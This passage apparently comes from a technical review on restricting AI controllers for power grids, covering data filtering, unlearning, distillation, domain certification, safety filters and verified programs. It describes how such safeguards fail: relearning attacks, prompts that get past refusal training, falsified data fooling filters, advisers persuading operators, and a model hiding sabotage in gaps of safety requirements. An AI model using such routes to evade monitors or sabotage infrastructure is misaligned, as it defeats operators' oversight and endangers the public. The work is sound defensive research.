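A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Data filtering leaves some of the text out of this exercise. If $x_{d,t}$ is token $t$ of document $d$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{d}\sum_{t} m_{d,t}\,\log p_\theta\!\left(x_{d,t}\mid x_{d,<t}\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $m_{d,t}$ is 1 for permitted text and 0 for excluded text. A filter that works on whole documents gives every token in a document the same value of $m$.

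O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest open test of such a filter in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They first used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 papers on the subject. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier, which decided whether to exclude it. More than 90 percent of documents never reached the classifier, so filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the keywords flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set.

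The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the excluded biology, they scored no better than chance when judging each answer separately, but somewhat better in multiple choice, where the options can contain clues. Choosing the longest answer was right 46 percent of the time on the original test. Training stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on that test, where guessing gives 25 percent, so the baseline for comparison was modest.

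O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the excluded papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards that developers add after training. The main safeguard of that kind in the comparison was circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal signals only when it processes harmful text.

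Resistance to deliberate retraining is most useful for models that anyone can download. It matters less for a utility's controller, because an intruder who could retrain the controller could probably also replace it. But a utility will want to update its model on its own manuals and logs, and a routine update should not restore the knowledge that the builders removed. When the experimenters trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the withheld knowledge.

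If the filter catches everything, the model never learns the excluded knowledge, but it can still use what it reads later. The filtered models performed well on questions about the excluded biology when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both safeguards was harder to attack than a model with only one. But no combination withstood an attack that retrained the model and then supplied the passage with the question. For a grid controller, the passage could be a web search result or an attachment to a work order.

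Filters also miss small amounts of unwanted text in otherwise acceptable documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Similarly, a manual on substation maintenance might contain one paragraph on bypassing a relay's password. A filter that works on whole documents would have to keep that paragraph or remove the entire manual.

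Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens from the training data. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove knowledge of medicine, a stand-in for more dangerous subjects, while keeping knowledge of biology. In one version, the model still saw the filtered tokens as context but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced the tokens, so the model did not see them either.

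They measured the effect by how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to become equally good at predicting medical text. For the largest model, the ratio was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with hidden tokens. The ratio grew with model size, which is encouraging because filters would be of little use if larger models could fill in the gaps. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

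Both experiments targeted subjects made up of specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such knowledge but not for general tendencies, because in other research, models trained on less toxic text did not become reliably harder to misuse. By that reasoning, a filter could probably remove instructions for attacking a particular relay, but it is much less likely to remove the ability to persuade people, which a model can partly learn from almost any conversation.

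A restricted controller would need a filter that keeps only a small part of the training text, and the shortage of text would then be a problem. If one token in a thousand in a 500-billion-token collection concerned power grids (an invented share), the filter would leave 500 million tokens. At the ratio in *Deep Ignorance*, about 80 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 6 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Repeating the text or generating more would help, but neither experiment shows how well a model reads and writes after so much text is removed.

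### Unlearning

To make a finished model unlearn a subject, the builder collects a "forget set" of texts on that subject and a "retain set" of texts on what the model should still know. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common training objectives:

$$\text{Gradient difference:}\quad \mathcal{L} = L_{\text{retain}} - L_{\text{forget}}$$

$$\text{Maximum entropy:}\quad \mathcal{L} = L_{\text{retain}} + L_{\text{uniform}}$$

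$$\text{Representation misdirection:}\quad \mathcal{L} = L_{\text{preserve}} + L_{\text{misdirect}}$$

In the first, $L_{\text{retain}}$ and $L_{\text{forget}}$ are the ordinary prediction errors on the two sets, so training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. Prediction error has no upper limit, so the method can keep lowering $\mathcal{L}$ by damaging the model further. The second has a natural end point, because $L_{\text{uniform}}$ reaches zero when the model assigns every next token the same probability. The third pushes the network's internal signals for unwanted text in a random direction and holds the signals for other text close to their original values.

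All three can make a model appear to lack knowledge. Lee and colleagues tested how reliable that appearance is in an ideal case. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same outputs as the English-only one, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. When both were trained further on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one, so its parameters had evidently kept much of the Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

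These unlearning methods therefore leave knowledge in the "learned but suppressed" state. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which even a little training on harmless, unrelated text restored the knowledge. It also cites a finding that much of the effect of representation misdirection comes from noise that the model adds to its own signals when it recognises a dangerous topic. The model must therefore still know enough about the topic to recognise it.

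Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws might fail to notice and avoid them. An assistant that checks relay configurations, for example, would be worse at its job if it couldn't recognise a dangerous setting. Repeated unlearning also does cumulative damage, because each round starts from a model that the previous round has degraded. A utility that ran a new round whenever somebody published a new flaw in its equipment would eventually have a noticeably worse model.

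### Rebuilding what is gone

Even complete removal might not last, because a model may be able to work out the missing material from what it still knows. Barez and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit of unlearning. They distinguish knowledge, such as a fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. A builder can look for the documents that teach a fact, but there may be no documents that specifically teach a capability. In their examples, one model reconstructs a security exploit from basic programming concepts, and another loses a route to a dangerous chemical but finds a new one that starts from different materials.

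The paper surveys problems and contains no experiments of its own, so these examples show what could happen but not how often it does. It also doesn't discuss infrastructure controllers. The dangerous subjects it covers are mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the models it discusses are mostly general language models.

Still, the argument is easy to apply to a control room. Suppose a utility removes all text about attacks on relays from a model that writes switching instructions, but keeps programming, network protocols and the relay manuals. The manuals specify which message opens a breaker, and a model that can program can write code to send it. That code is enough to open the breaker if the relay accepts commands without checking who sent them. Otherwise, the model would also need to find a flaw in the relay's software, which it couldn't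 do from the manuals alone.

How much removed knowledge a model can rebuild therefore depends on how much relevant knowledge it keeps. A general model that has lost one hazardous subject keeps nearly everything it would need to rebuild that subject, while a controller restricted to knowledge of the grid keeps very little. The restricted controller should be safer in this respect, but the restriction offers no protection against blackouts, because causing one requires only knowledge of the grid.

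### Distilling into a fresh model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. For each text $x$ the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, and the student's parameters $\theta$ change to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid x)}{p_\theta(v\mid x)}\right]$$

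where $v$ runs over the possible tokens. The expression in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree exactly.

The bilingual model in the Korean experiment was also a student, but its initial parameters already contained Korean. Lee and colleagues trained another student, with random initial parameters, to imitate the English-only model. This student relearned Korean about as slowly as its teacher. The result suggests a practical method: the builder suppresses a subject in a general model by ordinary unlearning, then distils that model into a fresh one. The student copies the teacher's behaviour, while any hidden knowledge of the subject remains in the teacher's parameters.

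Lee and colleagues tested this on the two languages and on arithmetic, where the model was meant to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. In both settings, distillation made relearning much slower than unlearning alone did, and in some cases nearly as slow as in a model that had never seen the subject. The outcome depended on the teacher. After maximum-entropy unlearning, the arithmetic teacher still solved 80 percent of the addition and subtraction problems and 1.3 percent of the multiplication and division problems. After representation misdirection, the figures were 62 and 6.8 percent, and the student distilled from that teacher did less well.

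Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one instead of discarding it. Their method, called UNDO, mixes the suppressed model's parameters with random noise $N$ before distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, each parameter shrinks to 40 percent of its value and gains a small random amount, $0.06N$. Distillation then repairs the wanted skills. More damage makes the removal more durable, but the repair then takes more computing power. At its strongest setting, UNDO was about as resistant to relearning as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. The builder also needs to label only about 0.01 percent of the training data, whereas a filter has to classify all of it.

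Results were less clear-cut on Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic general model with 2 billion parameters. UNDO slowed the model's relearning of hacking and weapons-related biology but lowered its score on a broad test of knowledge by 4.88 percent, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to a short repair phase, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training. This explanation is plausible, but only a longer run could confirm it.

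A fresh student comes close to the "never learned" state, while a student made with UNDO falls between that and suppression, depending on $\alpha$. For a restricted controller, the builder could go further and train the student to imitate the teacher only on questions about the grid. Outside knowledge could still get in through the teacher's answers, since a general model might respond to a question about protecting a relay by describing how people attack one. The builder could filter those answers before training the student.

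A general teacher model is unnecessary when a calculation can supply the right answer. The grid foundation models, for example, learned from conventional power-flow solvers, which contain no knowledge of people or software. Distillation from a language model is worth considering mainly for the parts of the job that involve text.

### Refusing requests outside the domain

The cheapest option is to leave a general model's knowledge alone and train the model to decline requests outside its domain. The builder pairs off-topic questions with a fixed refusal $r$, such as "I don't know", pairs questions about the grid with good answers, and minimises

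$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in domain}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{off domain}}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is a question and $y$ its answer. The excluded knowledge is again "learned but suppressed", and users regularly find prompts that get around such training. One might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject in order to decline questions about it, and earlier work on toxic text did find that filtering made refusal harder to teach. Rathi and Radford report the opposite for medicine, where models with filtered tokens learned to refuse more reliably than unfiltered ones. Builders can therefore probably combine the two methods.

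Trained refusal comes with no guarantee. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, propose a separate check that does provide one, for any prompt an attacker might write. It requires a general model $L$ and a much smaller guide model $G$ that has trained only on text from the domain. The procedure, called VALID, has four steps:

1. The general model writes an answer $y$ to the prompt $x$.
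2. The check computes $L(y\mid x)$, the probability that the general model gives this answer to this prompt, and $G(y)$, the probability that the guide would produce the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. If $\log_2\frac{L(y\mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN_y$, where $N_y$ is the answer's length in tokens and $k$ is a threshold that the operator chooses, the user receives the answer.
4. Otherwise the general model tries again, up to $T$ times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

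Let $M(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the whole system returns the text $y$. Then, for every possible prompt $x$,

$$M(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN_y}\cdot T\cdot G(y)$$

The proof starts with a single attempt. The system returns $y$ with probability at most $L(y\mid x)$, the probability that the general model writes it, and can return it only if $L(y\mid x) \le 2^{kN_y}G(y)$. Over $T$ attempts, the total probability is therefore at most $T\,2^{kN_y}G(y)$. The prompt doesn't appear in this bound because the guide never sees it, so rewording the prompt can't raise the limit.

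Suppose, with invented figures, that $k = 5$, $T = 1$, and the guide gives each token of an off-topic text a probability of $2^{-7}$, or 1 in 128. A 20-token text then has a bound of $2^{(5-7)\times 20} = 2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion. If the guide gives each token of a text about the grid a probability of $2^{-4}$, the bound is far above 1 and restricts nothing. But an off-topic text of four tokens has a bound of $2^{-8}$, or 1 in 256, which is a weakness for control because commands to equipment are often short.

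Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system combined a general model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. With $k$ set so that the check wrongly rejected 10 percent of proper answers, 95 percent of off-topic samples in all three domains had a bound below $10^{-10}$. The general model alone scored 73.4 percent on a standard set of medical questions. With VALID, the score fell to 66.7 percent when every off-topic sample had to have a bound of at most $10^{-5}$, and to 47.7 percent at $10^{-10}$.

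The guarantee limits only the probability of each individual text. A forbidden message can be worded in an enormous number of ways, and their combined probability could be much higher. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add them all up in practice, so they certify the system against a finite sample of off-topic texts. The guide also evaluates an answer without its question, so the check might accept "once a year" for a question about how often to shower as well as for one about how often to file tax returns, though the answer is reasonable only for tax returns.

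A small guide may also fail to distinguish similar-looking sentences with opposite meanings. A guide trained on switching instructions would accept both "open coupler 4" and "close coupler 4" as ordinary text, even if one of them would black out a city. VALID would leave all of the general model's knowledge in place, but it could help keep a control room assistant from writing malware or chatting about politics if the check covers everything the model writes, including any messages to software tools.

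### Keeping a small domain and dropping the rest

Most of these experiments removed one subject from a model that was supposed to stay general-purpose. Few of them resemble the problem of restricting a controller's knowledge, as the table shows.

| Work | What the model should keep | What it should lose | Test of what remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Nearly everything | Weapons-related biology | Up to 10,000 steps of retraining |
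| Rathi and Radford | Nearly everything, including biology | Medicine | Exams, written answers, retraining |
| Lee and colleagues, main experiments | English, or addition and subtraction | Korean, or multiplication and division | 500 steps of retraining |
| Emde and colleagues, medical system | Medical answers | Answers on other topics | Bound on the probability of each text |
| Michaud and colleagues, language models | Python code | Everything else | None |

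Michaud and colleagues tried to cut a general model down to one skill by pruning, which deletes parts of the network. They estimated how much removing each neuron would change the error on the wanted task. They deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first, then briefly retrained the network on that task to repair the damage.

Deleting neurons would be a clean way to make a narrow model if each skill had its own neurons, but skills are often entangled. Michaud and colleagues took networks that had learned two unrelated families of the odd-or-even task and deleted as much as they could while keeping one family recoverable. The other family often remained partly recoverable too. Ordinary training does not favor keeping skills in separate places. According to a common theory, networks also represent more features than they have neurons, so each neuron has to serve several features. Deleting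 a neuron shared by wanted and unwanted skills would then damage the wanted ones, while keeping it would preserve part of the unwanted ones.

A change to the training objective solved the problem in these small networks. Before pruning, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on the wanted task alone, with a penalty on the size of each neuron's parameters as a group:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

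Here $g$ runs over the neurons, $i$ runs over the parameters of each neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the task needs them. In the example they describe in detail, they could then delete more of the network without harming the wanted skill, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any stage.

In a language model with a billion parameters, deleting neurons at random worked about as well, after some retraining on Python, as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python. The method evidently found no distinct set of Python neurons. Pruning still needed less data to reach the same performance at a given size than training a small model from scratch or distilling one from a larger model.

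Anyone building a restricted controller therefore faces a trade-off between efficiency and resistance to relearning. Pruning is efficient because the new model inherits parameters from the old one, but inherited parameters also allowed the bilingual model to relearn Korean so quickly. Training a student from scratch takes more compute, but the student has no earlier knowledge to recover. Michaud and colleagues tested their language models only on Python, so nobody knows how much knowledge of history or chemistry survived the pruning.

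Unlearning is the least suitable of the four methods for such a severe reduction. It requires a forget set of examples to unlearn, and nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't about power grids. A builder could use a random sample of the internet, but web pages and grid manuals share the same grammar, arithmetic and common sense, so training the model to forget the pages would conflict with training it to retain the manuals. The conflict would be smaller between English and Korean, which have much less in common.

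Filtering and distillation from a fresh start are more promising, because the builder only has to specify what goes in. The main finding behind both is that a model is slow to learn what its parameters never contained, and this should hold at least as well when the builder leaves out nearly everything. Whether the result would be a competent assistant is much less certain. None of these experiments trained a model for a control room, and none tested how quickly a model trained on a small domain learns the excluded subjects.

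Some general ability has to remain. A model that reads work orders must understand written instructions, and an intruder can put instructions in a work order. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use information about a subject withheld from their training when it was supplied in the prompt. A narrower model would probably be worse at this, but if it can follow an unfamiliar maintenance manual, it may also be able to follow a sabotage manual.

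## Letting a general model advise while a limited component acts

A utility could leave a general model's outside knowledge in place but not let it control equipment directly. In the grid agents that Al-Refai and colleagues reviewed, the language model works out what the user wants and plans the work, while ordinary engineering software does the calculations. Some designs also put a safety filter between the model and the grid.

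### One request through the chain

Suppose an operator asks for the cheapest way to make the three lines into the city satisfy N-1 this afternoon. The language model works out which lines and hours the operator means and which actions are available, and writes this in a format that engineering software can read. A power-flow solver calculates the flows and cost for each candidate action. The model picks a plan from the results and submits it as a command. A safety filter predicts what the command would do to the grid and either releases or blocks it. If the filter releases the command, the ordinary control system carries it out, with or without an operator's approval.

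| Part | What it has knowledge of | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Language, people, software and much else, plus the grid data in its prompt | Call the solver, propose commands, write to the operator |
| Power-flow solver | Network layout, equipment limits, generation and demand | Calculate flows and costs |
| Safety filter | Network data and a list of limits | Release or block a command |
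| Operator | Training, local experience, contact with other control rooms | Approve, reject or replace a plan |
| Conventional controller | Its settings and targets | Operate particular breakers and power plants |

The general model has broad knowledge, and only the limited component has access to equipment. This works only if the access limits hold, because the knowledge that a restricted controller would lack is still in the system.

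Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, propose a rule for the first half of the chain: the system may report a number only if a trusted tool calculated it and the result passed an explicit check. They propose this because a language model has no built-in way to distinguish a solver's number from one it generated itself, and both look equally convincing. If the check fails, the system retries a limited number of times and then reports the failure.

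*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) describes a filter that accepts only four kinds of command from a language model: change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the demand at one point, or do nothing. The model has no credentials for the equipment, so anything else it writes has no direct effect on the grid.

### The condition for releasing a command

Let $x$ be the current state of the grid, $a$ the proposed command, and $\hat f(x,a)$ the state that the filter predicts will follow. Rafy's filter releases the command only if

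$$\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ is well formed}\}\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\hat f(x,a)\in S\} = 1$$

where each term is 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The safe set $S$ contains the states in which the network is still connected, every line and generator is within its limits, and cuts in demand stay within a fixed budget. If the command fails the test, the filter does nothing to the grid, lists the limits that the command would have violated, and passes the problem to a human or a separately certified controller.

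Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside $S$, assuming that every command passes through the filter, the equipment obeys only released commands, and the prediction is exact. Most of the difficulty is in meeting these assumptions. The proof itself is short, because the filter releases a command only when the predicted state is in $S$, and an exact prediction matches the real state.

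Here is how a filter could handle the three lines into the city. They carry 80 megawatts each, with a limit of 100. The language model proposes opening the coupler, which would move 45 megawatts to a longer route. On most days that is the best plan, but today a line on the longer route, call it line D, already carries 70 of its permitted 100 megawatts. (The figures are invented.)

| Plan | Each of the three lines | After one of them fails | Line D | Result |
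|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 80 | 120 | 70 | Fails N-1 |
| Open the coupler | 65 | at most 97.5 | 115 | Overloads line D |
| Move 40 MW of generation | 67 | 100 | 70 | Acceptable |

The filter blocks the coupler command because 115 is above line D's limit. A conventional dispatch program then substitutes the third plan, which costs more but keeps every line within its limit. The program could instead keep the original proposal to open the coupler and also move some generation. However, the coupler sends 45/240 of the power over the longer route, so the total would have to fall to 160 megawatts to bring line D back to 100. That would mean moving 80 megawatts of generation, twice as much as in the third plan.

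The example also shows a gap in Rafy's safe set, which covers only the state immediately after a command. Doing nothing would pass the test, since 80 is below 100, even though losing one line would then black out the city. A utility could fix this by repeating the check with each line removed in turn.

### Backup controllers, shields and barrier functions

For many machines the safe response to a bad command is to stop, but a grid has no equivalent of stopping. Blocking a command leaves the grid in whatever state it was in, which may already be dangerous. The Simplex arrangement, an older idea from control engineering, addresses this by pairing a complex main controller with a simple backup that engineers trust. A monitor lets the main controller act only while the backup could still take over successfully:

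$$\hat f(x,a)\in R$$

$R$ is the set of states from which the backup can still prevent a blackout. It is smaller than $S$, because a grid can be within all its limits and still be in a state where the backup couldn't prevent a blackout if something failed. Suppose the three lines carry a total of 240 megawatts and one of them trips. The relays tolerate 120 megawatts on each remaining line for five minutes, and the backup has to shift 40 megawatts of generation to power plants near the city. If those plants can increase their output by 10 megawatts a minute, the backup finishes in four minutes. If they can add only 5 megawatts a minute, it needs eight minutes and the city loses power. The monitor should allow 240 megawatts in the first case and refuse it in the second.

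Simplex is attractive because engineers have to prove things only about the monitor and the backup. The main controller can be as complicated as they like, and could include a language model.

A shield applies much the same idea to a learned controller that chooses from a list of actions. Engineers use a simplified model of the system to calculate beforehand which actions in each state leave a safe way to continue. The shield then removes the other actions from the list, or replaces an unsafe choice after the controller has made it. Calculating the safe actions for every state becomes impractical on a large grid, because nine substations alone could have some 88,000 layouts.

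Control barrier functions suit commands that vary smoothly, such as a generator's output. Engineers choose a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety, and require that

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The closer the system is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. From this condition it follows that $h(t)\ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so a system that starts on the safe side never crosses the edge. Given a proposed command $u_{\text{prop}}$, the filter picks the closest one that satisfies the condition:

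$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt}(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

For a single line, $h$ could be its spare capacity. With 20 megawatts to spare and $\alpha$ set to 0.1 per minute, the flow may rise by at most 2 megawatts a minute. If the main controller's command would raise it by 3, the filter reduces the increase to 2. With 5 megawatts to spare, the limit falls to 0.5. The method doesn't work for a coupler, which is either open or closed, and it can't prevent the sudden jump in flow when another line trips.

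### When the filter's data are wrong

Rafy tested the four-command filter on a standard network with 14 buses and 20 lines. A random generator stood in for a language model under attack and proposed unsafe commands in 421 of 500 trials. A simple text filter that looked for suspicious wording let 210 of them through. The four-command filter let none through because it checks a command's physical effect, regardless of how the request was worded. Each check typically took about a fifth of a millisecond on this small network.

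The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, as Rafy acknowledges, because the same grid model determined both which commands counted as unsafe and which ones the filter blocked. The more informative experiment gave the filter wrong data. With errors of up to 20 percent in the demand at each bus, the filter accepted 5.63 percent of unsafe commands. When the true line limits were 20 percent lower than its recorded limits, it accepted 30.09 percent. Entering deliberately low limits would reduce such mistakes but also block some safe plans.

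A filter often relies on the same measurements as the language model, so errors in those measurements can make both wrong. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) simulated an attacker who had falsified the shared data. A filter that relied on that data approved 95 percent of unsafe requests, compared with 3.1 percent for a filter that also used independent meter readings. Simplex and shields have the same weakness because both assume that the monitor receives accurate information about the system's state.

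Even with perfect data, a filter checks only for the harms it was written to detect. Rafy's filter uses the linear approximation of power flow, which leaves out voltage, so a command that caused a voltage collapse without overloading a line would pass. It also checks one command at a time and could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that together leave the city with no reserve. Because it has no record of what the operator wanted, it will also release a safe switching action proposed for the wrong substation if the language model confuses two of them.

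### Language-model agents with and without a solver

Several groups have measured how much the engineering software contributes by giving the same grid problems to language models with and without it.

| Test | Without a solver | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Power flows on a 118-bus network (Rojas and colleagues) | Average error of 54 to 99 MW per line | Under 0.003 MW |
| Scheduling electric car charging over 20 days (Rojas and colleagues) | 209 to 265 kWh a day undelivered | 28 kWh, the optimum |
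| Repairing 39 faulty grid cases (Rojas and colleagues) | 3 repaired | 17 repaired |

*VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) found a similar gap on 150 multiple-choice questions about power flow. The models answered 42.7 to 49.3 percent correctly on their own and 97.3 to 100 percent when they could run a solver.

An average error of 54 megawatts per line would make a language model useless for checking whether a line with a 100-megawatt limit is overloaded. The test used fairly recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. On a 14-bus network, the error was only 2 to 5 megawatts, so a demonstration on a small grid can be misleading.

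The near-perfect results with a solver are mainly evidence that the models called the right tool and copied its output correctly. As Rojas and colleagues point out, an agent that calls a solver should obviously reproduce the solver's answer. For car charging, the agent took about 30 seconds to produce each day of schedules, compared with less than one second for running the optimiser directly. The slower method lets the utility make requests in ordinary language.

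The repair test is closer to a control room's work, and there the agent failed more often than it succeeded. It repaired 8 of 13 cases on the 14-bus network but only 3 of 13 on the 57-bus network, where it often ran out of permitted steps. Some of the improvement from the unaided model's 3 repairs to the agent's 17 comes from repetition, since the agent could check its work and try again while the unaided model had a single attempt. The repair agent also ran on GPT-4o, a much older model, so newer ones would probably do better.

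Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) report higher success rates in *Grid-Agent*. A language model writes a plan, and the system applies it to a copy of the network, checks the result with a power-flow calculation, and undoes the plan if it hasn't helped. Four of the six language models they tried solved every scenario, and the other two solved 63 and 44 percent. The networks were small, with at most 69 buses, and the permitted actions included installing batteries wherever the model chose, which no dispatcher can do during an emergency. The paper reports no run without the checking step, so we don't know how much that step contributed to these results.

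When a solver handles the arithmetic, the remaining errors tend to come from how the language model sets up the problem. Tripathi and colleagues trace their agent's few wrong answers to misinterpretation during a long chain of reasoning. *PFAgent* (2026) warns that general models silently alter network specifications even when writing simple power-flow code. This is a serious mistake because the solver then gives an exact answer for the wrong network. A filter with its own copy of the network data would catch some of these cases.

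An agent can also stop checking too early. The benchmark *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) tests for this by scoring how an agent spends a limited budget of checks and whether evidence supports its claims, as well as whether the final answer is right. That seems like the right thing to measure for N-1, where a plan can look secure because the agent never tried removing the one line whose loss would show that it isn't.

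### Approval by habit, persuasion and other connections

If an operator approves each command, many of the filter's gaps matter less, because the operator may notice, for example, that a plan is for the wrong substation. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends a human in the loop for similar reasons. The protection depends on how carefully the operator keeps checking.

Suppose the operator receives 20 proposals a day and one in 200 has a fault that the filter can't detect (both figures are invented). The operator then sees one bad proposal every ten days, among 199 good ones, and could easily start approving proposals without checking them, especially in a busy control room. Swissgrid automated its human step because it was such a bottleneck. The utility could test its operators by occasionally inserting a plan with a known fault, though each test would take time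 and use up some goodwill.

Al-Refai and colleagues note that advice from a system with no power to act can still shape an operator's decision under time pressure. They also found that most papers on grid agents include no study of whether the agents' explanations help people decide better. One system they reviewed, a dispatch assistant called GAIA, sometimes gave correct recommendations too late or with too little urgency during rare events. Even correct advice can therefore do damage through its timing or emphasis.

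It can be hard to tell whether a system only advises. Al-Refai and colleagues describe GAIA as explicitly advisory, with dispatchers making the final decisions, while Rafy's comparison lists it among systems that execute actions. A utility would do better to trace where a system's output goes than to rely on how it is described.

The utility could give a general model less room to persuade the operator by setting up the operator's screen to take figures directly from the solver, show several plans side by side, and hide the model's prose unless the operator asks for it. This loses some of the convenience of a language model, and the model can still influence the outcome by selecting which plans to submit.

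The design's most serious weakness, at least for the kind of harm that restricted controllers are meant to prevent, is that the filter checks only commands sent to the grid. In the British and Hugging Face incidents, the agents acted over the internet, and no check on power flows would have stopped them. An adviser that can search the web, send email or run code can also act through those tools, and it has the knowledge to do so. Unless the utility separately limits each of those connections, the design gives some protection against blackouts but none against attacks on other systems.

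### Having the model write a program that runs alone

A utility can avoid most of these problems by using the general model only at the design stage. The model writes a small control program, engineers verify it, and the program then runs without the model. This leaves no adviser that could persuade anyone or reach the internet while the grid is operating.

David Dalrymple, who then directed a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), set out this approach for power grids in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025). Grid experts, with help from AI, first translate safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage, into mathematics. An advanced AI system then produces a narrow application for one grid, together with a proof that the application meets the requirements. A separate proof-checker has to verify the proof before anyone deploys the application. Afterwards,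 operators monitor whether the real grid still matches the mathematical model.

The proof-checker lets people use a program from an AI system that they don't fully trust. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small program that engineers know well can check one mechanically.

For the lines into the city, the program could be a single rule that opens the coupler if line D carries 55 megawatts or less, and otherwise moves 40 megawatts of generation. Suppose the program is required never to push line D above 100 megawatts. Opening the coupler adds at most 45 megawatts to line D, which brings it to at most 100. Moving generation doesn't change line D's load. These are the only two cases, so the program meets the requirement. It also contains nothing about software or people, and an engineer can read all of it.

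The requirement is incomplete, though. If one of the three lines fails while the coupler is open, more power shifts to the longer route. If the routes are treated as simple parallel paths, the longer one would carry about 62 megawatts instead of 45, and line D could reach 117. The grid is still unsafe despite the correct proof, because nobody specified that line D must also withstand a failure elsewhere. A filter has the same weakness, but a verified program is worse at handling unexpected situations because the general model is no longer there to interpret them.

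A general model trying to sabotage the grid could also look for such gaps in the requirements and use them to hide a fault. Hiding one would be much harder in a one-line rule than in a large neural network, which is a good reason to prefer the simplest program that does the job.

*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a less strict approach. A small learned controller practises grid switching, and a language model periodically reviews the controller's stored experience and replaces poor actions with better ones. The language model's knowledge reaches the controller only as examples of grid actions, so the controller should learn very little about anything else. But the controller is a trained network with no proof of safety, and it could learn any recurring mistakes in the examples.

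### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple's article described the plan behind Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme that began in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical work with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would also build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through "gatekeepers" that verify its output. Under that plan, the programme would have been the most direct large-scale test for infrastructure of having a general model advise while a limited component acts.

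In late 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team and moved the £18 million to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The reason given in an interview published by ARIA (2025) was that ordinary progress in AI would probably supply many of the required abilities soon anyway.

It then cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, the category that includes power grids, and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to advances in AI, which disproved the programme's hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. Based on that hypothesis, the programme had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat interface. Existing application projects continue to their planned end.

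Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. Possible applications still include energy dispatch, grid modelling, and a Simplex-style system in which engineers would certify the main controller, monitor and backup together. The plan reports no verified controller for a working grid.

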